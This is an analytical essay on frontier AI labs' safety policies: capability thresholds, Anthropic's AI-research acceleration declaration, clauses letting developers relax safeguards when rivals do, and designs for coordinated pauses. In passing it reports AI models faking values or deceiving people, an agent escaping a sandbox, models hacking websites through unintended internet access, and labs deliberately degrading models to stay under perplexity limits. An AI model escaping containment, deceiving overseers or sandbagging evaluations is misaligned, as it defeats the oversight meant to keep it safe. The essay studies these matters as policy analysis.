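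Anthropic could instead have tried to keep *M* and raise the other side of the inequality, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It can't do all of that alone, because severe penalties have to come from governments or customers. No penalty would have made it possible to build security against state attackers in two years. When a company can't build the required safeguard, a larger *F* leads it either to pause or to hide the capability better.

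### Dangers that nobody is testing for

Some early critics thought it sensible to make safeguards depend on risk, but had the more basic objection that these policies make them depend on the risks a developer notices. Although a test can show that a model is dangerous, it can't show that one is safe, at least with the present understanding of how models work. A long list of passed tests may make everybody overconfident.

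A danger that isn't on the list has no threshold or test, so the developer has nothing to declare or hide. Even familiar kinds of danger can be missed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the report's main threat models leave out cyberattacks.

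Others have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which developers would act as though they had written their thresholds several years ago and adopt whatever measures they would have promised then. Somebody writing in 2020 might well have called for a pause in development once a model appeared to deceive people or to fake having the right values. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued.

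This accusation isn't quite fair, because nobody made the promise in 2020 and it is easy in hindsight to pick thresholds that models have passed. But it points to a real weakness. A capability that looks like an obvious reason to stop when it is five years away tends to look like a borderline case when it arrives, and by then the developer has a product that depends on how that case is judged. Mowshowitz expects labs to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise nobody would write a strict one, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher when a model is about to cross the threshold.

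### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company tracks this ability because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. The table draws on the company's policies and the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic owes once a model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | An "affirmative case" explaining how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
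| March 2025, upper level | The model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | Safeguards so costly that the company might have had to pause |
| February 2026 | The model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Work towards the relevant goals in its roadmap |
| July 2026 | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review |

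The lower level ended in February, as did the duty to produce an affirmative case. The remaining duties require real work, but Anthropic can carry them out while it keeps training and selling models.

"Double the rate of progress" is a demanding standard, and making researchers twice as productive would fall far short of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

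Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers are only one input to better algorithms, because experiments also need computing power. If the two inputs matter equally and computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the required speed-up at about ten times by now, because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. A threshold of "researchers work twice as fast" would therefore have applied long before a threshold of doubled overall progress did.

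### The declaration of November 2026

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic published its next report in August, after the wording of the threshold had changed again. It said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that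 "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR released a broader study, which a small team had produced over 11 weeks using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the main caveats. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times if other labs' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.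 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers.

Without METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models, outsiders would have struggled to detect a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could attribute the data to a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. Data from the unreleased models rule that out. In terms of the declaration rule, *d* was low until Anthropic gave METR access.

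Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In the first week of November, it said in its S-1, the filing US companies make before a public offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, read the findings and thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing and declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

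Anthropic declared nine months after it made declaring less burdensome. This looks like a success for the new rule, but other factors also favoured declaring. METR had just published an estimate of about two, so there was little left to conceal. A company that misleads investors in an S-1 can face lawsuits, so the penalty for concealment had also risen. Investors may also like to hear that a company's AI is making its research much faster, in which case declaring this capability benefits the company. They would be much less likely to welcome news that the model can coach amateurs in biological weapons.

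The August report is a better test because the milder duties already applied, METR hadn't yet published its estimate, and nobody outside Anthropic could easily check. Anthropic told the public the more reassuring part of what it believed. One shouldn't make too much of this, because its central estimate was below two and it gave METR the private version, which made the comparison possible. But lowering *M* evidently didn't get the public a full account, which came after METR had looked inside Anthropic.

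The words "observe or expect" allow a company to declare before the danger has fully arrived, as Karnofsky's buffer was meant to do. The company can also base its declaration on what it expects to happen, and so avoid conceding that it should have declared in the summer.

### Choosing a yardstick

Because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, two honest analysts can disagree about whether a company has doubled its pace. A simpler measure would reduce such disagreement, and OpenAI has proposed one. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on *perplexity*. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, included his proposal in a broader plan. Under the plan, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that their safeguards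 are adequate before passing each limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Its perplexity is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability it gave to what actually came next. If that probability is one quarter every time, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were guessing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

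Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it gives a single number on a continuous scale, it takes little compute, and evaluators can use fresh text that no model has memorised. Models split text into pieces of different sizes, but evaluators can correct for that. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and Pachocki has published the company's scores.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab close to the limit would want to look worse, which is generally easier than gaming a benchmark in the usual way, to look better. For example, it could omit from its training data the kind of text it expects in the test, or submit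 a version of the model whose predictions it has deliberately made less accurate.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards it for success. This can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore keep building more capable systems while staying within the limit, which would only make one route to capability harder than another.

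*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A model can become harder to monitor while its perplexity stays the same. If monitoring is the concern, a direct test of it seems a better trigger, such as whether reviewers catch a model instructed to misbehave. Perplexity is easy to measure, so it could still serve as an early signal that such a test is due.

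The plan also specifies almost nothing about what the declaration rule would trigger. It doesn't state where the first limit lies, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. As evidence of its own good faith, OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The escape prompted that pause, rather than a perplexity score. An escape is harder to define away than a test result, although a developer that doesn't monitor its agents closely may never learn of one.

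## Clauses that let a developer relax when a rival does

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written terms that let them lower their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, and Anthropic has changed its terms twice. Small changes in wording between versions determine who can trigger a clause and how far safeguards can fall.

### The texts side by side

Anthropic's first policy almost ruled out relaxing safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. It based a model's required safeguards on how much risk the model added to a baseline. Anthropic (2023) excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", reasoning that catastrophic risks from those models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to pose such risks. The baseline could still change for other reasons, such as better defences against biological attacks. The only exception for a rival's conduct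 was an "extreme emergency". For example, a rogue state might be scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless it was stopped, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors in a footnote, which Anthropic kept in its March 2025 revision. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

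OpenAI's clause followed in April 2025, with stricter conditions. It covers both danger levels in OpenAI's framework, High and Critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised to release nothing above medium risk.

The table also includes the three terms about competitors from Anthropic's July 2026 policy. In that policy, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

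| Policy | What the rival does | What the developer may or must do | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scales so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions substantially | Consults governments and makes its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation |
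| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards in that area of capability | Confirms this rigorously, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival, with information to prove it |
| Anthropic, July 2026, first term | Is clearly not about to develop a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
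| Anthropic, July 2026, second term | Can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Must match or exceed the rival's risk reduction, with delays if necessary | Needs strong evidence about every rival that has a highly capable model or soon will |
| Anthropic, July 2026, third term | Adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily delay anything |

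OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. OpenAI says the group considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments" by companies whose models have crossed the same thresholds. The conditions in the table don't apply to this judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce an adjustment, because the judgement doesn't formally count as one.

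A drafter can test the three older clauses against two kinds of rival, one that wants a lead and one that would welcome lower safeguards everywhere. The 2023 exception offers the second kind nothing, because an ordinary competitor can't trigger it, but it also doesn't deter the first kind, which can rush ahead knowing that Anthropic will hold back. The 2024 footnote deters the first kind but rewards the second. Any leading developer can trigger it, perhaps merely by announcing what it is about to build, and it doesn't limit how far Anthropic may relax its safeguards. OpenAI's clause has both effects to a lesser degree, because the rival must actually have developed or released the system and OpenAI must keep its safeguards above the rival's level.

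The 2024 footnote may have influenced nobody, because many people seem to have missed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had described the original policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting". One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees explaining, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them. A competitor that believed this would have expected Anthropic to stay strict whatever other developers did.

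Anthropic replaced its clause without ever invoking it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains why he didn't want to keep the clause and invoke it when the time came. He expected that invoking it would alarm nobody, and that other developers would conclude they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used its clause. It had an obvious incentive to use it in the summer of 2026, when its Astra model approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which gives some idea of what OpenAI would gain by relaxing its safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger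 safeguards. By then it was also rewriting the whole framework, so the 2025 clause may not remain in its present form.

### Starting low instead of starting high

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed its default safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

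If developers could all see each other's safeguards, the difference between the two policies would matter little to a rival, because under either one Anthropic is strict if its rivals are careful and less strict if they aren't. As with Schelling's Marshall Plan example, the same pair of responses can look like a penalty for carelessness or a reward for care, depending on the baseline.

Whether a company starts strict or starts low matters when the evidence about its rival is poor. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, and Anthropic gets conclusive evidence only 40% of the time in either case. If it starts strict and relaxes on proof that the rival is careless, it will stay strict in 80% of cases. If it starts low and tightens on proof that the rival is careful, it will be strict in only 20%. Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have,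 and often even what their models can do, so inconclusive evidence would be normal. He sees this as a reason not to promise more. A company that promised to pause unless it could prove that its competitors were careful might have to make a large sacrifice that nobody thought useful.

Poor evidence also changes which rival benefits. A rival that wants a lead benefits from a strict starting point, because it can secretly cut corners while Anthropic remains careful. A low starting point removes that advantage and gives such a rival a reason to show that its safeguards are good, since it would rather have everyone careful than everyone rushing. This is the best thing about the new approach. However, a rival that would welcome lower safeguards everywhere can now bring Anthropic's down by keeping quiet about its own safety work, whereas under the old policy it had to be visibly careless and take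 the blame.

A single competitor that stays quiet can prevent the second of the 2026 terms from being met, because that term requires strong evidence about every competitor. If each of five competitors has an independent 90% chance of making a convincing case, the chance that all five do is 59%.

The 2026 terms also leave a gap. Anthropic must delay if it clearly has no close competitor, or if it falls short of competitors who have all shown that they are careful. Neither duty applies if a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown, which is the situation that people who worry about an AI race mostly have in mind. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so, but a rival can't rely on that. Karnofsky describes these terms as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to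 the coordination problem, and thinks that both their benefits and their drawbacks are small.

### Why a careful developer might want the clause

The argument for relaxation clauses is that the risk from powerful AI depends on everyone who builds it. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. METR had the same worry in 2023, when it advised developers to write some flexibility into their policies.

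Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. The pause would energise them and probably help them raise money and hire. They might then take the lead with worse safeguards than the company that paused.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. A company will often be unable to show that a model is safe but also unable to persuade others that it is dangerous, and if it pauses then, it may look deluded. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against weapons misuse, and despite a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky also suggests that someone who is winning a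 race can propose a draw more credibly than someone who has dropped out.

This is a strong argument against promising to stop alone for years. It is a much weaker argument for lowering safeguards that take little time or money, because a developer can keep those and stay competitive. Anthropic makes this distinction in its policy. It commits to keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse regardless of its competitors, and only its most demanding measures depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause, however, covers every safeguard in the affected area of capability.

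Any developer can also make this argument. If three developers each believe that they are the careful one, each has a reason to stay ahead of the other two, and none of them stops. An outsider can't find out which one is right by asking them. Knowing what each would do with its lead would help, but neither OpenAI's clause nor the 2024 footnote requires the developer to spend any of the time it saves on safety.

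### How one lax developer can lower everyone's safeguards

Suppose two developers score 90 on a scale where 100 is the best known protection, and both have a clause like OpenAI's. An outsider then releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 40. Each developer must stay more protective than the outsider, so each may drop to 45. If both do, the average across the three falls from 73 to 43, even though only the outsider started with weak safeguards.

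The fall stops at 45 because developers must stay ahead of the outsider. Anthropic's 2024 footnote had no such requirement, so a developer using it could have gone lower. But the limit depends on the least protective developer. If a newcomer arrives at 20, the others may follow it down to 25. If somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, users can train its safeguards away, and staying "more protective" than that requires very little.

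Recovery is slower than decline. If the outsider improves from 40 to 60, the other two have to move above 60, say to 65, but they have no explicit duty to return to 90.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Whether lowering them from 90 to 45 meets that condition depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose an attempt to misuse a model succeeds 10% of the time if its safeguards are at 90, 55% at 45 and 60% at 40.

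| How attackers choose | Chance of success before the two relax | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| They always use the weakest model | 60% | 60% |
| They use one of the three at random | 27% | 57% |
| They try all three in turn | 68% | 92% |

People who defend the relaxation are thinking of the first row: if determined attackers already go to the outsider, the other two developers' safeguards protect nobody. This is true only if every attacker knows which model is weakest and can use it. The risk doubles in the second row.

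The first row also makes sense only for misuse. A rival's badly contained model doesn't make a developer's own model less likely to escape its control, so each model adds a separate risk. The same is true of models that sabotage their developers' research. OpenAI's framework covers both misaligned models and malicious users, so anyone applying its clause would need a separate argument for each.

### How small additions become a large total

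Relaxation clauses rely on marginal risk, which developers often measure against a baseline that keeps rising.

Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 1% before any powerful models appear. Five developers then release one each, and each release adds one percentage point. Every developer compares the world just before its release with the world just after and honestly reports an increase of one point, but the chance ends up at 6%. If developers report the relative increase instead, later releases look better than earlier ones, because the first doubles the risk and the fifth raises it by only 20%, from 5% to 6%. The same thing can happen with releases from a single company, because a developer's own older models are part of the world before its next release.

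One remedy is to measure risk from a fixed baseline. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that companies define their thresholds as absolute risk above that of a world without AI, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would otherwise have been impossible. A developer then couldn't count its model as less risky because competitors had released similar ones. A model that would add three points of risk on its own might add only one when others with the same abilities are already available, but its developer would still have to count all three.

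A fixed baseline doesn't by itself limit the total, since five models that each pass the test can still add five points between them. A regulator could also cap the total, for example at three points above the world without AI. The first three releases would then use up the allowance, and the fourth developer would have to stop even if it was the most careful of the five. Developers would expect this and hurry to release before the allowance ran out, so the cap would itself contain a perverse condition unless the regulator also allocated shares.

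OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model has reached the High level for biological weapons, it compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, a baseline that no later release can change. But when it decides whether the safeguards for that model are sufficient, it takes into account the risk from other companies' models. A model can therefore stay at High indefinitely while OpenAI comes to consider weaker safeguards adequate for it.

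In its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Under that policy, the fifth developer in the example would have to discuss the total risk of 6% as well as the one percentage point it added. This would inform the public but wouldn't oblige the developer to hold the model back.

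### Who decides that the risk is small

To use a relaxation clause, a developer has to conclude that relaxing would add little risk. Williams and Freund write that if Anthropic had left its promise to pause in place and then used its escape clause to avoid pausing, it would have been rewarded for calling the added risk small, whether or not it was.

Suppose safeguards cost a developer 100, and it may drop them if doing so adds less than one percentage point of risk. Its analysts' honest estimates of the added risk range from 0.2 to 2 points. The company saves 100 if it settles on an estimate below one point, so it has an incentive to favour arguments for low estimates. The analysts can produce such estimates without lying, through their choice of which competitor to compare the company with and which attackers to consider. They can also take a pessimistic view of the competitor's safeguards,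 about which they know little.

To avoid declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, a developer plays down what the model can do. Under a clause that lets it relax when a rival does, it can admit that its model is dangerous, as long as a rival's is too. It also gains from publicising how capable and badly protected its competitors' models are. Some of this information would be useful to the public, but the developer has a reason to exaggerate.

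The rewrite of Anthropic's policy weakened this incentive without removing it. Anthropic no longer needs a marginal-risk argument to avoid a pause, but it can still use one to justify going ahead. It must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from proceeding, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties apply only if the company itself has determined that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry. This gives it a reason to judge the risk moderate, but avoiding disclosures is a much weaker motive than avoiding a pause.

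### Public notice, board approval and a fixed floor

Drafters have three main answers to these problems. The first, public notice, has become weaker over time. Under METR's suggested 2023 wording, a developer would first have to exhaust other ways of dealing with the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Under Anthropic's 2024 footnote, the company only had to acknowledge the overall level of risk. OpenAI has to acknowledge that it is making an adjustment. Karnofsky would now tone down METR's wording, because he thinks it was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger.

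Notice lets outsiders challenge the developer's reasoning, especially if the developer has to share its evidence about the rival, as OpenAI does. But it may also lead other developers to relax. GovAI's earlier brief found six developers that indicate they weigh their own risk against that of competitors' models, so when one of them announces that it has relaxed, the other five learn that the baseline has moved. Williams and Freund similarly worry that other companies might use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying Anthropic's new reports.

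Board approval gives the decision to people who aren't competing from day to day. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the report containing it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. At OpenAI, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees them. Directors still learn most of what they know about the risk from executives, and would also like to save the cost of the safeguards.

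Requiring board approval may do more good through its effect on rivals, because it makes relaxation less certain. With the invented payoffs used earlier, the clause deters the rival that wants a lead without tempting the other to rush if both think there is a 25% to 50% chance that the pledger will relax. A board that lowers this chance from 60% to 40% removes the second rival's reason to rush and still deters the first. If the board never approves anything, the chance falls to zero and the clause no longer deters either rival.

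A fixed floor, a minimum that the developer keeps whatever anyone else does, reduces what a rival can gain. If the two developers at 90 have a floor of 70, the outsider at 40 can bring them down by 20 points instead of 45. When attackers pick a model at random, their chance of success then rises from 27% to 40% with the floor, or to 57% without it. The floor also limits what a developer can save with a clever argument about marginal risk. But it limits the threat as well, so a rival that wants a lead has less to fear.

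Anthropic's existing protections against weapons misuse are a floor of this kind. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't set a floor, because the level of protection it requires falls when the other developer's safeguards weaken. A floor also has to rise as models improve. Anthropic designed its protections mainly against individuals and small groups with modest resources, and they would not protect a model well if a foreign intelligence service wanted to steal it. The company promises to keep them at least as robust, but its plan for more dangerous capabilities consists partly of research goals, which guarantee no particular level of protection.

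Anthropic's board can also change the floor by changing the policy after consulting the Trust. One critic of the February rewrite objected on LessWrong that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can alter the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had worked for about a year to get this one altered. Both have a point, because a competitor deciding what to release next month can treat the floor as fixed, but one planning its safeguards for the next two years would be unwise to rely on it.

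## Pauses that depend on the state of the race

Most pledges to pause depend on the race differently from relaxation clauses. The developer keeps building until some condition holds, and then stops. It may offer to pause if everyone else does, if its lead is large enough to allow a pause, or when the frontier (the most capable models anyone has built) reaches a set point.

Each kind of pause creates a different temptation. If a pause requires everyone to join, whoever signs last can benefit. A follower can benefit from a leader's promise by hiding how close behind it is. If developers expect a freeze at a set point, they all have a reason to hurry before it starts.

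### If everyone pauses

Four developers would each gain 3 units from a joint pause, which takes effect only if all four sign. Once three have signed, they gain 9 units between them if the fourth signs and nothing if it refuses, so the fourth can demand up to 9 units from them for signing. A *hold-out* is a party that delays joining an agreement to get better terms or to gain from others' restraint.

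The last developer to sign may not get that much. It would lose its own gain of 3 by walking away, so the others may not believe its threat to do so. If half of the total gain of 12 went to the last developer and half to the other three, the three would pay it 3 in total. It would still end up with 6 and the others with 2 each, so every developer would rather sign last, and the race continues while they wait for one another.

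In return for joining the pause, a hold-out could ask for something other than money. It could ask to finish a training run it has already started, or to begin its pause a few months after everyone else, and a government could ask for chips.

A drafter can remove the veto by letting the pause start once three of the four have signed. This also helps if one developer really doesn't want a pause. If each of the four is 90% likely to be willing, all four are willing only 66% of the time, but at least three are willing 95% of the time.

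But the fourth developer now does better by staying outside. If the other three pause, each might gain only 1, because they lose customers to the fourth. The fourth might gain 5, from those customers and from a somewhat safer world, but it would get only 3 by joining. The other three would together pay up to 6 to bring it in, since each would gain 2 more. That is less than the 9 it could demand before, but its threat to refuse is now credible, because it needs at least 2 to make joining worthwhile.

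All four can see this before anyone signs, and each would prefer to be the one that stays out. If they decide separately, each developer finds signing and staying out equally attractive when each of the others has a 60% chance of signing. At that rate, the chance that three or more sign is only 48%.

When all four must sign, a developer that can't bargain gains nothing by staying out, because without its signature there is no pause to benefit from. Requiring everyone may therefore work better than a quorum if the drafter is fairly sure that all four want a pause and can prevent bargaining, perhaps by offering identical terms and a single deadline. Both rules are *assurance contracts*, pledges that bind their signatories only once enough others have signed.

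### If the leader is far enough ahead

A leader that is willing to give up part of its lead can pause without anyone's agreement. Suppose it is 8 months ahead and promises to pause until its lead has fallen to 6 months. If the follower keeps up a steady pace, the pause lasts 2 months.

But the leader knows only about the progress the follower reveals. A follower that hides 3 months of progress appears to be 11 months behind. The leader then pauses for 5 months, and when it starts again the follower is actually 3 months behind. Each month of hidden progress lengthens the pause by a month, so a follower that hid 6 months would catch up completely.

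Hiding progress would be expensive for a company that relies on sales, because customers can't buy a model they don't know about, but not for a military programme, which doesn't need customers.

A cautious leader could allow for hidden progress by pausing only while the apparent lead is above 9 months. This protects it from a follower that hides 3 months of progress. But if the follower is honest, the apparent lead is 8 months and the leader doesn't pause at all. A follower that wants a pause then has to hide its progress to get one.

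In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied a similar condition to whole countries. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, AI development in democracies can slow only by the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing by more than that could let the Chinese projects pull ahead.

Bauschard objects that the argument does not define what counts as a lead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. This ambiguity matters to a drafter because a leader that would rather not pause can choose the measure on which its lead is smallest.

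A leader can also race now so that it can pause for longer later. To pause for 12 months and still be 6 months ahead, the leader in the example needs a lead of 18 months. If it develops one and a half times as fast as the follower, its lead grows by half a month every month, so it has to race for another 20 months. In that time it makes as much progress as the follower would in 30. It may then be able to take the longer pause, but it will already have built the models it wanted to pause before building.

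Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges part of this problem, conceding that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can do more to pull the others towards better safety practices, though he says a company can set an example to some extent without being in the lead. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety induces others to race on both, which is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own safety standards are too low.

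A growing lead may also alarm the follower. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Even if Americans see a large lead as time to be careful, Chinese leaders might think they have little time left to act.

### When the frontier reaches a set point

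A pause can start when a model passes a stated test, or when a training run exceeds a stated amount of computing power. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity is a set point of this kind. Using a set point avoids the need to measure anyone's lead, but developers can tell when it is approaching.

A developer's gain from arriving first depends on what the others are allowed to do afterwards. Suppose the best model earns 10 a month, the second best earns 4, and the runner-up normally catches up in two months. Being first is then worth an extra 6 a month for two months, or 12. If everyone instead has to stop for a year as soon as the first developer reaches the point that triggers the pause, the runner-up still needs two months to catch up after the pause ends. Being first is then worth an extra 6 a month for 14 months, or 84.

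The rush can take away more time than the pause adds. If the set point is 12 months away and the prospect of a pause makes everyone work 25% faster, they reach it in 9.6 months. A two-month pause doesn't make up for the 2.4 months lost, and developers will also have had less time for safety work along the way.

A ceiling avoids much of this problem. No developer may go beyond the set point, but those below it can keep working until they reach it. The runner-up then catches up in the usual two months, and being first is worth 12 again. The leader will like this much less than a freeze, because it has to stop while its competitors catch up.

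If a freeze will stop developers from buying chips, they have a second reason to act early, because they gain by buying a year's supply before it starts. If it stops only training, they can keep buying chips and improving their algorithms until it ends. In the example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year. If both kept growing at that rate during a one-year freeze on training, the first model afterwards could use nine times as much effective computing power, and much of the delayed progress could arrive at once.

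A narrow pause may do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, but continued its research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The figure comes from a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It also doesn't measure other benefits of the pause. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it may have used them well.

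Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research than in blocking models that reach certain thresholds without better safeguards. If the cap applies to use rather than purchases, stockpiled chips are no help while the cap lasts, but they could still be very valuable when it ends.

### What AI companies proposed in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for tools to slow AI development but did not ask for a slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) covered it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on 28 July, and more followed. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge could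 help a lot in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The proposals that followed differ in what has to happen before anybody acts.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal or step | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees ask for tools to pace AI development | US government support for an international effort |
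| 12 September | Amodei's first step: outside evaluators with employee-like access | Nothing at Anthropic, which also wants governments to require it of other companies |
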